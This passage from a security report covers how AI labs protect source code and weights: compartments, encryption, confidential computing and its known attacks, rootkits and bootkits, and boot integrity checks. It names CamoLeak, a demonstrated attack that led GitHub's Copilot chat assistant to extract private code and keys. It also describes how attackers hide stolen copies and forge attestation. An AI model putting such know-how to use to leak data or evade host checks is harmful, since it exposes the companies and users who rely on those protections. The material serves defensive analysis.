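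A thief who copies the server's disks or backups then gets only scrambled data. A thief who controls the running server can still capture the smaller keys in use at the time, but not those for repositories that nobody has opened. The company can also shut off an account at the module without finding and re-encrypting every file. These protections don't affect a programmer whose request is valid.

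Threshold cryptography goes further by dividing a key into shares. In a three-of-five scheme, any three holders can perform the operation together, but two can learn nothing useful from their shares. Because the operation is mathematically impossible without enough shares, an administrator can't bypass joint approval by adding a false name to the list of approvers. The RAND scale introduces this measure at level 3, for a company's most sensitive keys. If all five holders' machines have the same flaw, however, an attacker can use it to collect the shares one by one.

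Before releasing a key, the key service may also require the server to prove what software it is running. This check is called remote attestation. Without it, a thief could send a valid request from a machine altered to save everything it decrypts.

### Compartments

Compartments, which are bodies of code or knowledge open only to a named group, limit how much a thief can find after getting past the access checks. If a company divides 100 people and its code into ten compartments of ten, an attacker still has a 63 per cent chance of controlling at least one person, but that person can expose only a tenth of the code. The chance of controlling someone in every compartment would be less than one in ten billion if the chances were independent. The real figure must be much higher, because the chances are not independent and some managers and administrators will belong to several compartments.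 Even so, compartments do the most to prevent the complete theft that the second condition requires.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with a fictional company. Its training team has devised a recipe that needs much less computing power than competitors use to reach a given performance. Dr. Chen, a researcher on the data team, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the training data. With no protection, a colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop. At level 1, the company encrypts and logs its communications, but any employee can still open the training team's repository. Critics describe OpenAI's shared repository in much the same way.

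Level 2 introduces an informal need-to-know rule. Dr. Chen can't open the repository, so her manager asks the head of the training team, who decides that a summary is enough. An attacker who takes over her account now gets the data team's material and the summary, but not the recipe. This relies on the judgement of busy managers, and no technical control stops one of them from sending the whole document to save time.

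At level 3 the company writes down the boundaries between compartments and enforces them through its access system. Each compartment has a codeword unrelated to its contents, a list of authorised people and its own confidentiality agreement. For example, a member of the training team might send another compartment a summary that leaves out the actual techniques. The summary goes through a logged channel, and the system raises an alert because nothing has passed between the two compartments before. Someone who tries to gather material from many compartments will leave a record of many such transfers.

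Level 4 adds separate encryption keys for each compartment and, where feasible, separate systems for managing them. An attacker with full control of every server in the data team's compartment therefore could not decrypt the recipe. Two authorised people must approve the summary, and a special transfer system re-encrypts it from the training team's keys to the data team's. The recipient's copy carries a unique mark so that the company can trace a leak to her. The operating system also tags any file she derives from the summary and blocks its export to unauthorised places.

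At level 5, the compartments are completely isolated from each other. The two teams work in separate, shielded facilities with equipment from different suppliers, and nobody has access to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Dr. Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. Administrators who aren't allowed to see technical content pass on her request, two training researchers write the summary, and a security officer reviews it. Two people then transfer it on a removable drive, which they wipe afterwards. An attacker who wants the contents of both compartments needs two separate operations.

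This thought experiment is somewhat simpler than a real company's problem would be. Dr. Chen has one question, which a short summary answers. A researcher who asks fifty questions over a year might receive fifty summaries that are harmless individually but together reveal most of the recipe. Reviewers would have to consider what the researcher already knows as well as the document in front of them, and that knowledge is much harder to assess with a logging system than the number of transfers.

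The components of the source code also have to run together. This is partly an advantage, because a programmer can use another team's component through its interface without reading its code. At level 3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want build systems to assemble sensitive components only when a particular job needs them, and to remove or lock the assembled version afterwards. This reduces the number of complete copies and how long they exist. However, the build system must be able to read every component it combines, so whoever controls it can get around the company's restrictions on who can read each one. The build system therefore needs at least as much protection as the most valuable compartment.

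The experts consulted for the RAND study strongly agreed that protecting insights requires compartments, but disagreed over whether the strictest versions are worth slowing research. The rule against belonging to two compartments is especially awkward in AI, where progress often comes from combining ideas about data, model design and training. RAND accepted in 2024 that many researchers and engineers need to know a model's design. A company might therefore reserve strict separation for a few techniques that are easy to carry away and likely to stay valuable.

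Anyone who can read code can also copy some of it by photographing the screen or retyping the text, but companies can make bulk copying harder. Level 3 of the RAND scale bans removable drives and limits screenshots and pasting into applications that the company does not manage. Linwei Ding copied Google's documents by pasting their contents into a notes application, which a strict clipboard rule might have blocked if it covered that application. The tagging at level 4 would address his method more directly, because the tags are meant to follow text into a new file.

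### AI assistants that read across compartments

An internal AI assistant can undo these divisions without anyone intending it. Programmers get more useful answers from an assistant that can read the whole codebase, so a company has a reason to give it wider access than any employee has. It may then suggest a few lines from a repository that the person asking isn't allowed to open. In the earlier example, if the 100 people in ten compartments shared such an assistant, they would be close to one group of 100 again, and a thief who controlled any one of them could ask about all the code.

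The remedy depends on how the assistant learned about the code. If it searches the repositories when someone asks a question, the company can run each search with that person's permissions, so that the assistant never receives a file they could not open themselves. This doesn't work if the company trained the model on the code, because training mixes everything into one set of weights, and the company can't restrict access to only the part that came from a particular compartment. It then has to keep sensitive code out of the training data or train separate models for separate compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that, from level 2, companies conduct a review before training a model on highly sensitive material and keep the resulting model within the same security boundary as that material.

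Level 4 also prohibits assistants that send code to an outside company's servers. This protects against leaks to that company, but an assistant running on internal machines can carry material between compartments just as easily.

Evidence for the risk comes mainly from demonstrations. The RAND study cites CamoLeak, a flaw that researchers demonstrated in 2025 in the chat version of GitHub's Copilot assistant. It allowed an attacker to use the assistant to extract source code and access keys from private repositories that the attacker had no permission to read. The case involved a commercial product and an outside attacker, so it doesn't show how often internal assistants reveal one team's work to another. Security staff at leading AI companies told the RAND researchers that they were increasingly concerned about such tools.

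### Protecting code and weights while a processor uses them

This section has so far assumed that the machine that decrypts the code keeps it private, which is a large assumption when the machine belongs to a cloud provider. The provider's administrators might read source code from a customer's memory, just as they might read weights. Python programs, which make up most of OpenAI's codebase, usually reach a server as readable text, so a training job may copy part of the company's code to every machine it runs on.

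Trusted execution environments are meant to remove the need for this trust. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that they let a cloud provider run the chip while the chip's maker secures it and the customer controls the data. On a modern server processor, the protected area can be an entire virtual machine. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor and the host's operating system never hold, and it is designed to detect tampering. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

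Large AI models run mostly on accelerators, chips such as Nvidia's graphics processors, so protecting the main processor is not enough. Nvidia extended this protection to its Hopper chips and then to its Blackwell chips, as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) recounts. In the design that *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes, the accelerator starts in a protected state, and the system encrypts its connections to the main processor and to other accelerators. The accelerator releases the session keys only after both chips have passed attestation. The weights, users' questions and the model's answers are then protected at every stage.

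The technology has advanced considerably since 2024, when RAND's experts thought it was not ready for production, but it still does not protect against a thief who logs in with a programmer's account.

### Attacks on trusted execution environments

Researchers have repeatedly broken these protections, and makers' decisions to issue fixes have depended largely on whether the attack requires physical access to the machine. Two attacks on AMD's version needed only control of the host's software. StackWarp let a malicious host run its own code inside protected virtual machines, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026). AMD issued most of the updates in July and October 2025, before the researchers published. Fabricked gave the host full access to protected memory and let it forge attestation reports, with a 100 per cent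 success rate, Tom's Hardware reported. AMD patched that flaw too. Cloud customers still have to find out whether their provider has installed such updates.

In a physical attack, someone fits a small device inside the server. Battering RAM, disclosed in 2025, costs about $50 and works against Intel's older SGX technology and AMD's SEV-SNP on machines with DDR4, an older type of memory (The Hacker News, 2025). In October 2025, TEE.fail extended the threat to servers with the newer DDR5 memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of the equipment at under $1,000, whereas earlier work had estimated about $170,000 for a comparable attack. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system.

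The most serious result of TEE.fail is that an attacker can forge the attestation reports that are meant to prove a machine's identity. Chuang and colleagues extracted the secret keys that fully updated Intel machines use to sign these reports, and could then make an unprotected computer pass as a protected one. They also ran work on Nvidia accelerators with no protection while passing Nvidia's attestation, and extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's latest server processors. If a company releases the key to its weights or code based on such a report, a thief who forges one may receive the key directly.

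DDRop, disclosed in September 2026, made physical attacks more practical. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built an attack device from $159 worth of parts and reported that it can be installed in minutes. After that one visit, an attacker who controls the host's software can do the rest remotely. On Intel's TDX, the researchers read the memory of another customer's protected machine and forged attestation for a machine of their own. The effect on AMD's equivalent is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

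The processor makers have mostly answered that they never promised to stop physical attacks like these. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research does not change the company's position that such attacks are out of scope, which Intel had already said of Battering RAM and a similar attack called WireTap. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. Both companies repeated the argument after DDRop. Nvidia acknowledged the TEE.fail findings and was preparing a statement, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

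AMD has not always applied this reasoning. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) covers another attack that requires physical access. The company considers this attack outside its threat model too, but released updates against it as an extra precaution. AMD probably treated the two attacks differently because it could fix this one in firmware, whereas TEE.fail exploits how the processor's hardware encrypts memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot change this on existing processors with an update.

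The weakness arises partly because the server hardware was designed to protect much more memory. Chuang and colleagues note that an earlier Intel design for personal computers had stronger memory protection but could cover only 512 megabytes, while the server version was built to cover a terabyte. Large AI models need the larger amount. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it unrealistic as of 2026 to wait for a robust hardware fix.

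The makers' position is consistent with their published documents, but customers get less protection than the usual description of the technology suggests. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider. A provider employs technicians who can open servers, and a government may be able to compel it to give access. An attacker could also tamper with a machine before delivery. These environments therefore protect customers fairly well from a remote administrator if the software is up to date, but customers still have to trust the people who can reach the hardware.

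These attacks are seldom the easiest way to steal source code, because an insider with a programmer's account can read the code without opening a server. They matter more for model weights, which a company can keep from nearly all its staff, and for any system that releases keys after attestation. Attestation also has a related problem that requires no device in the customer's server. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports that an attacker can divert a connection meant for a genuine protected machine to a compromised one, and that none of seven methods for tying the attestation to the connection prevented this.

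One practical response is to release keys only to particular machines in guarded buildings. Sakurai proposes that the organisation running a data centre sign a certificate for each processor's unique identifier, so that a customer can check who manages the machine as well as whether it is genuine. The check added about five milliseconds in tests on Intel systems. It would defeat a thief who runs a forged environment on a home computer. But it works only if attackers cannot touch the organisation's own machines, so it offers no protection from a technician who works in the building.

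## How a copy can be hidden in a host system and how hidden software is found

The scenario's third condition is that the host system can hide the stolen copy. Each layer of a system relies on the layer below it for information, so whoever controls the lower layer controls what information the upper layer receives. King, Chen and colleagues argued in *SubVirt* (2006) that this favors whichever side runs at the lower layer. Security software that runs beneath a rootkit should be able to find and remove it, while a rootkit that runs beneath the security software should be able to evade it. If both run in the kernel, neither has a built-in advantage.

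BlackX, an espionage tool that came to light in October 2026, installs a driver that runs inside the kernel. When a user tries to open one of the tool's files, the driver intercepts the request and starts the Windows Calculator instead, according to TecnoAndroid's *BlackX, il bootkit UEFI che aggira Secure Boot con Baton Drop*.

### What each layer can hide

In the application layer, a thief needs only an ordinary account to save the code under a dull name in a folder that nobody opens. File-listing tools will still show the file, but a person would have to notice it. Early rootkits replaced the programs that list files and running processes with versions that left some out. An attacker usually needs administrator rights to replace these programs. A defender can reveal what is hidden by running a clean copy of the listing program, or detect the replacement by checking whether the installed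 program has changed. King and colleagues note that such checks caught these rootkits easily, so rootkit developers moved their code into the kernel.

A clean listing program does not help against a kernel rootkit, which falsifies the list for every program. To install one, the attacker needs administrator rights and, on most modern systems, a way around the rule that the kernel loads only code with an approved digital signature. The rootkit has to alter the kernel's memory, which leaves traces there, and it often leaves a driver file on the disk. Disk space may also reveal hidden files. If the kernel hides five gigabytes of files but reports the true free space, the visible files and free space add up to five gigabytes less than they should. Attackers still use kernel rootkits. *The HoneyMyte APT evolves with a kernel-mode rootkit* (Shabab, 2025), a report for the security company Kaspersky,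 describes a recent case.

An attacker can hide software by installing a hypervisor beneath the existing operating system, which then runs inside a virtual machine. King and colleagues built two prototypes, one for Linux and one for Windows. The operating system can access only a virtual disk, which leaves out whatever the attacker has stored on the real one. Installing the prototypes requires enough privilege to change how the computer starts, which on many systems means administrator rights.

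The prototypes took up 228 and 251 megabytes of disk space, and the hypervisor and the attacker's own operating system used roughly 3 per cent of the machine's memory. They also made the computers slower to start:

| Time until the login prompt | Linux machine | Windows machine |
|---|---|---|
| Before installation | 53 seconds | 23 seconds |
| After an ordinary restart | 74 seconds | 54 seconds |
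| After someone cuts the power | 145 seconds | 101 seconds |

A user might well notice the longest of these delays but probably would not guess the cause. King and colleagues found few differences that a user would see once the machine was running.

Firmware is the hardest layer to clean. *Malware Buried Deep Down The SPI Flash* (Boutin and Vachon, 2018) describes LoJax, the first firmware rootkit that researchers found in a real attack. It was stored in a chip on the motherboard, so it could survive reinstalling Windows and even replacing the hard drive. But the attackers' tool could write to the chip only if the chip's protections were faulty or wrongly configured. A firmware rootkit also leaves a clear trace, because the chip's contents no longer match what the manufacturer supplied.

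Firmware chips are too small for most stolen code. They typically hold a few tens of megabytes, and the legitimate firmware fills much of that. The five gigabytes taken from Mistral would not fit, but a compressed copy of a small product might, and a few pages describing a training technique would. For a larger theft, the attacker could keep the copy on the disk and use the firmware to hide only the software that conceals it.

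### The claim that a rootkit could be undetectable

King and colleagues wrote that a hypervisor rootkit is fundamentally harder to find than ordinary malicious software but still leaves signs that a thorough detection system can observe. Press reports in 2006 went further, with eWEEK (2006) writing that their rootkit, SubVirt, becomes impossible to detect once the operating system is inside the virtual machine.

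Joanna Rutkowska, a researcher at the Singapore security firm COSEINC, went further with a prototype called Blue Pill. It used new virtualisation features in AMD's processors to place a very thin hypervisor beneath Windows. Naraine (2006), in *Blue Pill Prototype Creates 100 Undetectable Malware*, reported the claim that such software would remain "100 percent undetectable". The abstract of Rutkowska's talk at the HITB security conference says, a little more cautiously, that undetectable software "is possible (or soon will be)". It compares the approach to modern cryptography, which stays secure even when the method is public. If Blue Pill met that standard, even a defender who had read its source code couldn't find it.

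The main reply was *Compatibility is Not Transparency* (2007), by Garfinkel, Adams and colleagues at Stanford, VMware and elsewhere. They argued that people had confused two properties of virtual machines. A virtual machine has to run ordinary software correctly and fast, but it can do this without looking like real hardware to a program searching for differences. Its designers accept many differences because imitating the hardware exactly would make it too slow and take too much effort.

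Some differences are visible in the virtual machine's hardware. VMware's product always imitated the same Intel chipset, so a program could find two AMD processors and eight gigabytes of memory on an Intel motherboard from the 1990s. A hypervisor that gave the operating system direct access to the real devices would avoid such mismatches, but it would then have to stop those devices from exposing the hypervisor's own memory.

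A hypervisor also takes up entries in the processor's small store of recently used memory addresses. Garfinkel and colleagues wrote a program that measures the store's size twice, the second time while repeatedly triggering operations that a hypervisor must handle. If a hypervisor is present, the store seems smaller the second time.

Timing is the hardest difference to hide. Some memory accesses make the hypervisor do extra work and can take up to a thousand times longer than usual. The hypervisor can slow the computer's clock to conceal the delay, but a program can also time one operation against another, so every operation would have to slow down in proportion. According to Garfinkel and colleagues, a simulation that precise runs about 25,000 times slower than a real processor, so one second of work would take nearly seven hours. Even this would fail on a networked machine, because a program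 can use any message from outside as a clock. King and colleagues had earlier noted that a user could detect the delay with a wristwatch.

Garfinkel and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the argument. They considered only a hypervisor that passively imitates hardware, not one that tampers with the detection program. An attacker can tamper with a detector they already know about. King and colleagues had done this to Red Pill, a well-known detector, by adding 104 lines of code to one of their prototypes. A detector the attacker has never seen is much harder to defeat, so defenders have some reason to keep their methods private.

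The dispute became a public contest in August 2007 at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. Peter Ferrie, Nate Lawson and Thomas Ptacek presented ways to detect a hypervisor rootkit using counters outside the system the rootkit controls, eWEEK reported. According to *Virtualization Rootkit Wars* (2007), American researchers had challenged Rutkowska's team to a detection contest, and her team had answered with a list of conditions. Rutkowska spoke later that day. She argued that the methods did not quite work and released a rebuilt Blue Pill for anyone to download, according to eWEEK's *Time to Take Your Blue Pill*.

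Garfinkel and colleagues made the stronger case that a hypervisor cannot be perfectly invisible. They also questioned why an attacker would use a hypervisor rootkit, since detecting a hypervisor is easier than finding out whether trusted software has been altered. That reasoning works for a desktop computer that should have no hypervisor, but it has become less useful now that companies rent servers from cloud providers. These companies expect to find a hypervisor, so they need to know whether it is the right one and whether anyone has changed it. Small timing differences are unlikely to show either.

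Prevention may therefore be more useful than detection. Garfinkel and colleagues pointed out that a small, trusted hypervisor that loads first and refuses any unsigned hypervisor would stop these rootkits completely. But that protection depends on what the computer runs before the trusted hypervisor starts.

### Boot-level and firmware malware in real attacks

Attackers have put much of their effort into the first moments after a computer is switched on. Most modern computers start with firmware called UEFI, which loads a small program called the bootloader. The bootloader then loads the operating system. A bootkit is malicious software that takes control at this stage. It usually sits on the disk, which makes it both easier to install and easier to find than a firmware rootkit.

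Some firmware rootkits have stayed hidden for years. CosmicStrand had apparently been in use since the end of 2016, long before researchers began to describe such attacks publicly, according to Zawya's *CosmicStrand*. Ivan Kwiatkowski of Kaspersky said its discovery left researchers wondering what newer tools the attackers had built since. Scanners that read firmware can find such rootkits. One flagged MoonBounce, and researchers then found that the attackers had modified a single component, SecurityWeek reported. Kaspersky's *More elusive and more persistent* (2022) dates MoonBounce's first appearance to spring 2021, so it had been in use for less than a year when it was found.

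Bootkits have to get past Secure Boot, a feature that checks each component's digital signature before running it. BlackLotus, which criminals had been selling for $5,000 since October 2022, was the first publicly known bootkit to do this. *BlackLotus UEFI bootkit* (2023), an analysis by the Slovak security company ESET, found that it worked on fully updated Windows 11 machines. Microsoft had fixed the flaw more than a year earlier, but the signatures on the old, flawed bootloaders were still valid, so the attackers could supply one of these bootloaders and computers would trust it.

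BlackLotus occupied only about 80 kilobytes, but it made larger changes to the machine. It switched off BitLocker, the Windows disk encryption, because BitLocker can detect a changed boot sequence and would have prompted the user for a recovery key at the next start. It also turned off other Windows protections and left its files on a disk partition that an investigator can easily read. If an administrator had noticed that encryption was suspended for no known reason, that would have been a good clue that the machine was compromised.

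The same weakness could still be exploited more than three years later. In early 2026, attackers used the BlackX bootkit against diplomatic organisations in Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan, according to The Hacker News' *BlackX UEFI Bootkit Bypasses Secure Boot on Patched Windows Systems Missing Revocations* (2026). They already had administrator rights when they installed it. Every victim was running fully updated Windows, but updating does not withdraw trust from the old bootloaders, so an administrator has to do that manually.

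Few administrators revoked the old certificate, and Kaspersky complained that Microsoft had made the instructions hard to find on its website, according to Infobae's *Un software espía infectó equipos con Windows que tenían todas las actualizaciones* (2026). Administrators may also have delayed because a computer may fail to start if they revoke the old certificate before installing the new one. The old certificate expired on 19 October 2026, but computers continue to accept bootloaders signed with it until somebody adds it to the list of forbidden signatures. Microsoft has not given a date for doing this automatically.

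Other old components have caused the same problem. ESET (2026) found 11 Microsoft-signed bootloaders that an attacker could copy to most UEFI computers to bypass Secure Boot. Microsoft revoked them in June 2026. Nobody knows how many more are still trusted, because a public catalogue of these components has existed only since 2017, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Eleven Vulnerable UEFI Shims Enable Secure Boot Bypass*.

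Most of these attacks targeted Windows computers, but AI companies train and run their models mainly on Linux servers. The first known UEFI bootkit for Linux, Bootkitty, appeared in 2024. It seemed to be a trial version, worked on only a few versions of Ubuntu and could not start on a machine with Secure Boot in its default configuration, according to Help Net Security's *ESET researchers analyze first UEFI bootkit for Linux systems* (2024). It could also be detected because the kernel marked itself as modified and accepted an unsigned test component that it should have refused.

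A more serious warning for data centres came in October 2026. Alex Matrosov of Anthropic and Dan Holmes of Google had found a critical flaw in EDK II, the shared code that manufacturers use as the basis for the firmware of nearly all servers. They had arranged to keep the flaw private until January 2027, but a firmware maker published a fix that revealed the details months early. TechRadar's *Most data centers and servers on the planet could be vulnerable* reported no known attacks using the flaw, but warned that each manufacturer would have to update its own products, which could take months.

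Attackers can also hide software in equipment that administrators seldom inspect. In April 2026, American and British agencies warned about Firestarter, which infects Cisco firewalls, the devices that filter traffic between a company's network and the internet. It sits in a base layer beneath the software that customers normally update, according to iTnews' *'Firestarter' malware survives Cisco firewall patches*. During a normal restart, Firestarter saves itself to the disk as the firewall shuts down, then deletes that copy after the restart. The security updates that Cisco released in September 2025 blocked the route attackers had used to install Firestarter but did not remove it from firewalls that were already infected.

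### Comparing the host's account with one from outside

Investigators can use the same layered structure that makes concealment possible to find hidden software. They first record what the host reports about its files, running programs and network connections, then get the same information by a route that the suspected software does not control and compare the two. If a folder appears on the disk but not in the host's own list, something is filtering the list. Programs also cause harmless differences by creating and deleting files between the two readings, so investigators usually have to check several differences before they find one that matters.

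On a virtual machine, the hypervisor can provide the second account. *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (2003) proposed moving the detection software outside the monitored system, where it could still observe that system's memory and hardware. But a hypervisor has direct access only to numbered blocks of disk and memory, not to files or programs. In *Stealthy Malware Detection Through VMM-Based “Out-of-the-Box” Semantic View Reconstruction* (2007), Jiang, Wang and Xu developed a way to rebuild the files and programs from those blocks. In a longer version (2010), they reported that their prototype worked on real malicious software, including kernel rootkits.

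This method does not work on a trusted execution environment, because a detector in the hypervisor cannot read the protected memory. A company that adopts confidential computing to keep out its cloud provider therefore needs another way to look for rootkits inside the protected machine. The company may rely more on checking the software before it starts.

For a physical machine, an investigator can start the computer from a trusted disk or network server and read its storage before any hidden software runs. King and colleagues recommended unplugging the machine first, because one of their prototypes could fake a shutdown. It turned off the fans and disks but kept the memory powered, then continued running when the user pressed the power button. On some computers, the only visible difference from a real shutdown was a power light that blinked or changed colour.

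Cutting the power also erases the memory, which may hold the best evidence. Unplugging a firewall infected with Firestarter removes the malware, because it has no time to save itself, but the American cybersecurity agency CISA told federal agencies to copy the device's memory and submit it for analysis first. Help Net Security's *New Cisco firewall malware can only be killed by pulling the plug* (2026) adds that Cisco knew of only one reliable sign of infection, an unfamiliar running process, since attackers can easily rename the associated files. An investigator who unplugged the firewall before copying its memory might never learn what the attackers had done with it.

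Hidden software still uses processor time, disk space or the network, so unexplained use can reveal it. This evidence is weak on its own because normal use varies so much on busy computers. Suppose a company tests 10,000 servers, one of which has a rootkit, and the test wrongly flags 1 per cent of the clean ones. It will produce about 100 false alarms for one real case. The company can still use the test to choose which machines to examine from outside, but not to conclude that any one of them is infected.

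These comparisons find software that falsifies what the computer reports, but they miss a stolen copy in an ordinary file, because the host and the outside investigator both list that file. Using a rootkit to hide the file may even make the thief easier to catch, since it creates a discrepancy that draws attention to a file nobody would have looked at. To find a copy that isn't hidden this way, the company has to search the contents of its files, and a thief can prevent the search from recognizing the copy by encrypting it.

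### Stored code and running models

AI source code is easy to hide this way. Mistral's five gigabytes of code would take up about one part in 6,000 of a server with 30 terabytes of storage. Programmers' computers also hold legitimate copies of the code, so an investigator who finds one must still work out whether it should be there. Model weights are harder to overlook, because two terabytes of them would fill about 7 per cent of the same server and would not fit on most laptops.

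Running a frontier model in secret is much harder than storing it. To hold two terabytes of weights in memory, a thief would need at least 11 accelerators with 192 gigabytes each, roughly the capacity of Nvidia's B200. At about a kilowatt each, they would draw 11 kilowatts when busy, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers. In an office, somebody would notice the heat and noise. In a data centre that uses 100 megawatts, the same load is about 0.01 per cent of the total, too little to notice in the overall electricity bill.

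The accelerators are a better clue. They are expensive and usually in demand, so a company tends to track which team is using each one. A thief who controlled the host could make busy accelerators appear idle, but a power meter on the rack would still record the power they used. Comparing the meter's readings with the usage the host reports is another way to check the host from outside. Using stolen source code to train a new frontier model would take thousands of accelerators and could hardly go unnoticed, while a small model running on one accelerator would be easier to hide.

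These measurements help only if the thief uses the company's own machines. Someone who has already moved the weights elsewhere can run them on rented hardware, which the company does not monitor. Stolen source code does not have to run before it reaches whoever will use it, so a copy stored on the host would use almost no resources except disk space.

None of the rootkits and bootkits described here is known to have hidden an AI company's source code or weights, and none of the known thefts from AI companies involved a rootkit or bootkit. Attackers used them mainly to keep their access to a machine and disable its defences. These uses would probably also make more sense against an AI company than hiding a copy would, because a stored copy goes out of date, while an intruder with lasting, hidden access can copy the newest code at any time.

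An employee has even less reason to alter a kernel or firmware. Doing so would take administrator rights and unusual skill, and the copy would remain on a machine that the company owns and can inspect at any time. Storing the code in a personal cloud account or on a home computer requires neither the rights nor the skill, and the company generally cannot search those places without the employee's consent or a court order. Ding's uploads stayed in a personal cloud account for months. The employee must first get the code out of the company's network, but after that does not need technical methods to hide it.

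## Checking that the host has not been altered

Integrity checks compare the current state of a system with a known good one. They cannot detect the theft of source code, because copying a file does not change the original. They can detect changes a thief makes to the host system to hide the copy or keep access to the machine, such as replacing a system program, adding a driver to the kernel or installing a bootkit. An employee who saves the code in an ordinary folder makes none of these changes. Integrity checks therefore reduce the third probability in the scenario, that the host can hide the copy, only when the thief tampers with the host.

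### Hashes and file-integrity monitoring

Most integrity checks rely on a cryptographic hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short, fixed-length fingerprint called a hash. A common one, SHA-256, produces 256-bit hashes. The same input always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change gives a completely different one. In hexadecimal, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" starts with 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" starts with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, or to construct an input that produces a given hash.

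In file-integrity monitoring, an administrator makes a list of the hashes of important files while the machine is in a known good state. A monitoring program later recalculates the hashes and compares them with the list. A list for 300,000 files takes up less than 10 megabytes. It should be kept on another machine, because otherwise an intruder with administrator rights could alter a program and replace its hash in the list.

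Without changing the list, a kernel rootkit can defeat the monitor by giving it the original version of a file while the computer runs the altered one. Reading the disk from outside the suspect system avoids this.

The company also has to decide which files to monitor. Software updates change many system files at once, so the monitor needs the new hashes in advance or it will raise thousands of false alarms. Companies usually leave out databases, logs and programmers' working folders because they change all day, even though these are good places to hide a stolen copy.

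### Measured boot

A monitor that runs inside the operating system cannot observe what happened before the operating system started. Measured boot covers this period. Each component hashes the next one before starting it and records the hash where later software cannot overwrite it.

This record is usually in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with between eight and 24 registers that each hold one hash. Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, in *RFC 9683*, a 2024 document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, explain the procedure for routers, switches and firewalls, and servers with a TPM work in much the same way. Software cannot write a value of its choice into one of the registers that record the boot. It can only "extend" the register, which means that the TPM calculates

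new value = H(old value || H(component))

where H is the hash function and || means joining two pieces of data end to end.

In a toy version with three-digit numbers, the machine uses simple arithmetic in place of SHA-256. It joins the old value and the component's fingerprint into a six-digit number, squares that number, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. The machine starts a firmware driver with fingerprint 214, a bootloader with fingerprint 385 and a kernel with fingerprint 762. An attacker then replaces the bootloader with one whose fingerprint is 386.

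| Component measured | Fingerprint on the intact machine | Register on the intact machine | Fingerprint on the altered machine | Register on the altered machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 000 | – | 000 |
| Firmware driver | 214 | 931 | 214 | 931 |
| Bootloader | 385 | 074 | 386 | 449 |
| Kernel | 762 | 169 | 762 | 264 |

The kernel is the same on both machines, but the final values differ because each value depends on all the earlier ones.

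The altered bootloader measures the kernel, so it can record a false fingerprint. In the toy version, if it records 660 instead of 762, the register changes from 449 to the expected 169, and the attacker can find 660 by trying at most a thousand numbers. With SHA-256, the same search would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, or roughly 10⁷⁷. A computer making a billion billion attempts a second would need more than 10⁵¹ years.

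The attacker cannot remove the entry either, because the calculation works in only one direction, as Arthur and Challener explain in *Platform Configuration Registers*. Restarting the computer clears the register, but the firmware then measures the altered bootloader again before running it.

The altered bootloader can still make the later entries misleading. It could record the hash of the genuine kernel and then start a different one. An investigator who finds a wrong entry should therefore distrust everything recorded after it.

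A single register may combine thousands of measurements, so the computer also keeps a log that lists them individually. The log is an ordinary file that an intruder can edit, but anyone can repeat the calculation from its entries. If an intruder has changed, removed or reordered an entry, the result will not match the register.

The chain depends on the code that makes the first measurement, because nothing measures that code. An attacker who alters this code can record the expected value for every component while running something else. Manufacturers can protect it by storing it in memory that nobody can rewrite, or by making the hardware accept only signed updates.

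### Blocking unsigned components

Measured boot does not stop the altered bootloader from running, but Secure Boot refuses to run any component that lacks an approved signature or hash. According to the US National Security Agency's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025), the firmware first compares each component with a list of forbidden hashes and certificates, then with a list of permitted ones.

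When a computer's settings favour a fast start, the firmware may skip these checks for components that it uses often or that have not changed. The firmware checks only as far as the bootloader, which then has to check the kernel.

Secure Boot cannot prove to another computer that it is working. The TPM records Secure Boot's settings in one of its registers, but a remote check covers them only if it reads that register. The NSA warns that some administrators assume Secure Boot is on because the computer has a TPM or encrypts its disk. Either feature can work without Secure Boot.

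A TPM can also use its measurements locally by releasing a disk-encryption key only when certain registers hold the expected values. BitLocker, which the BlackLotus bootkit had to switch off, can work this way.

### Remote attestation

Because an intruder who controls a computer can falsify any check that it runs on itself, remote attestation has another computer, called the verifier, assess the evidence:

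1. The verifier sends a random number that it has never used before.
2. The TPM signs a report containing this number and the register values, using a private key that never leaves the chip. The computer sends the report and its log.
3. The verifier checks the signature and the random number, recalculates the registers from the log, and compares the logged hashes with reference values for approved software. It also rejects a report that took too long to arrive.
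4. A server that controls access uses the result to decide whether to admit the computer to a network or give it a key.

The random number stops an intruder from altering the machine and then sending a good report saved beforehand. An intruder could also pass on the report of a healthy machine nearby. To prevent this, Fedorkow and colleagues require the TPM's signing certificate to include the same serial number as the certificate that identifies the machine. This protection depends on the physical security of the chip, because someone who steals a TPM and puts it in a counterfeit device may be able to make the device look authentic.

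*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes using attestation to protect a machine-learning model on a customer's device. The manufacturer releases the model, or the key to an encrypted copy already on the device, only after the device passes attestation. An AI company can protect source code the same way, for example by requiring its build servers to pass attestation before every job. An intruder who installed a bootkit on one of these servers would lose access to new code at the next check, but code the server had already decrypted would remain exposed.

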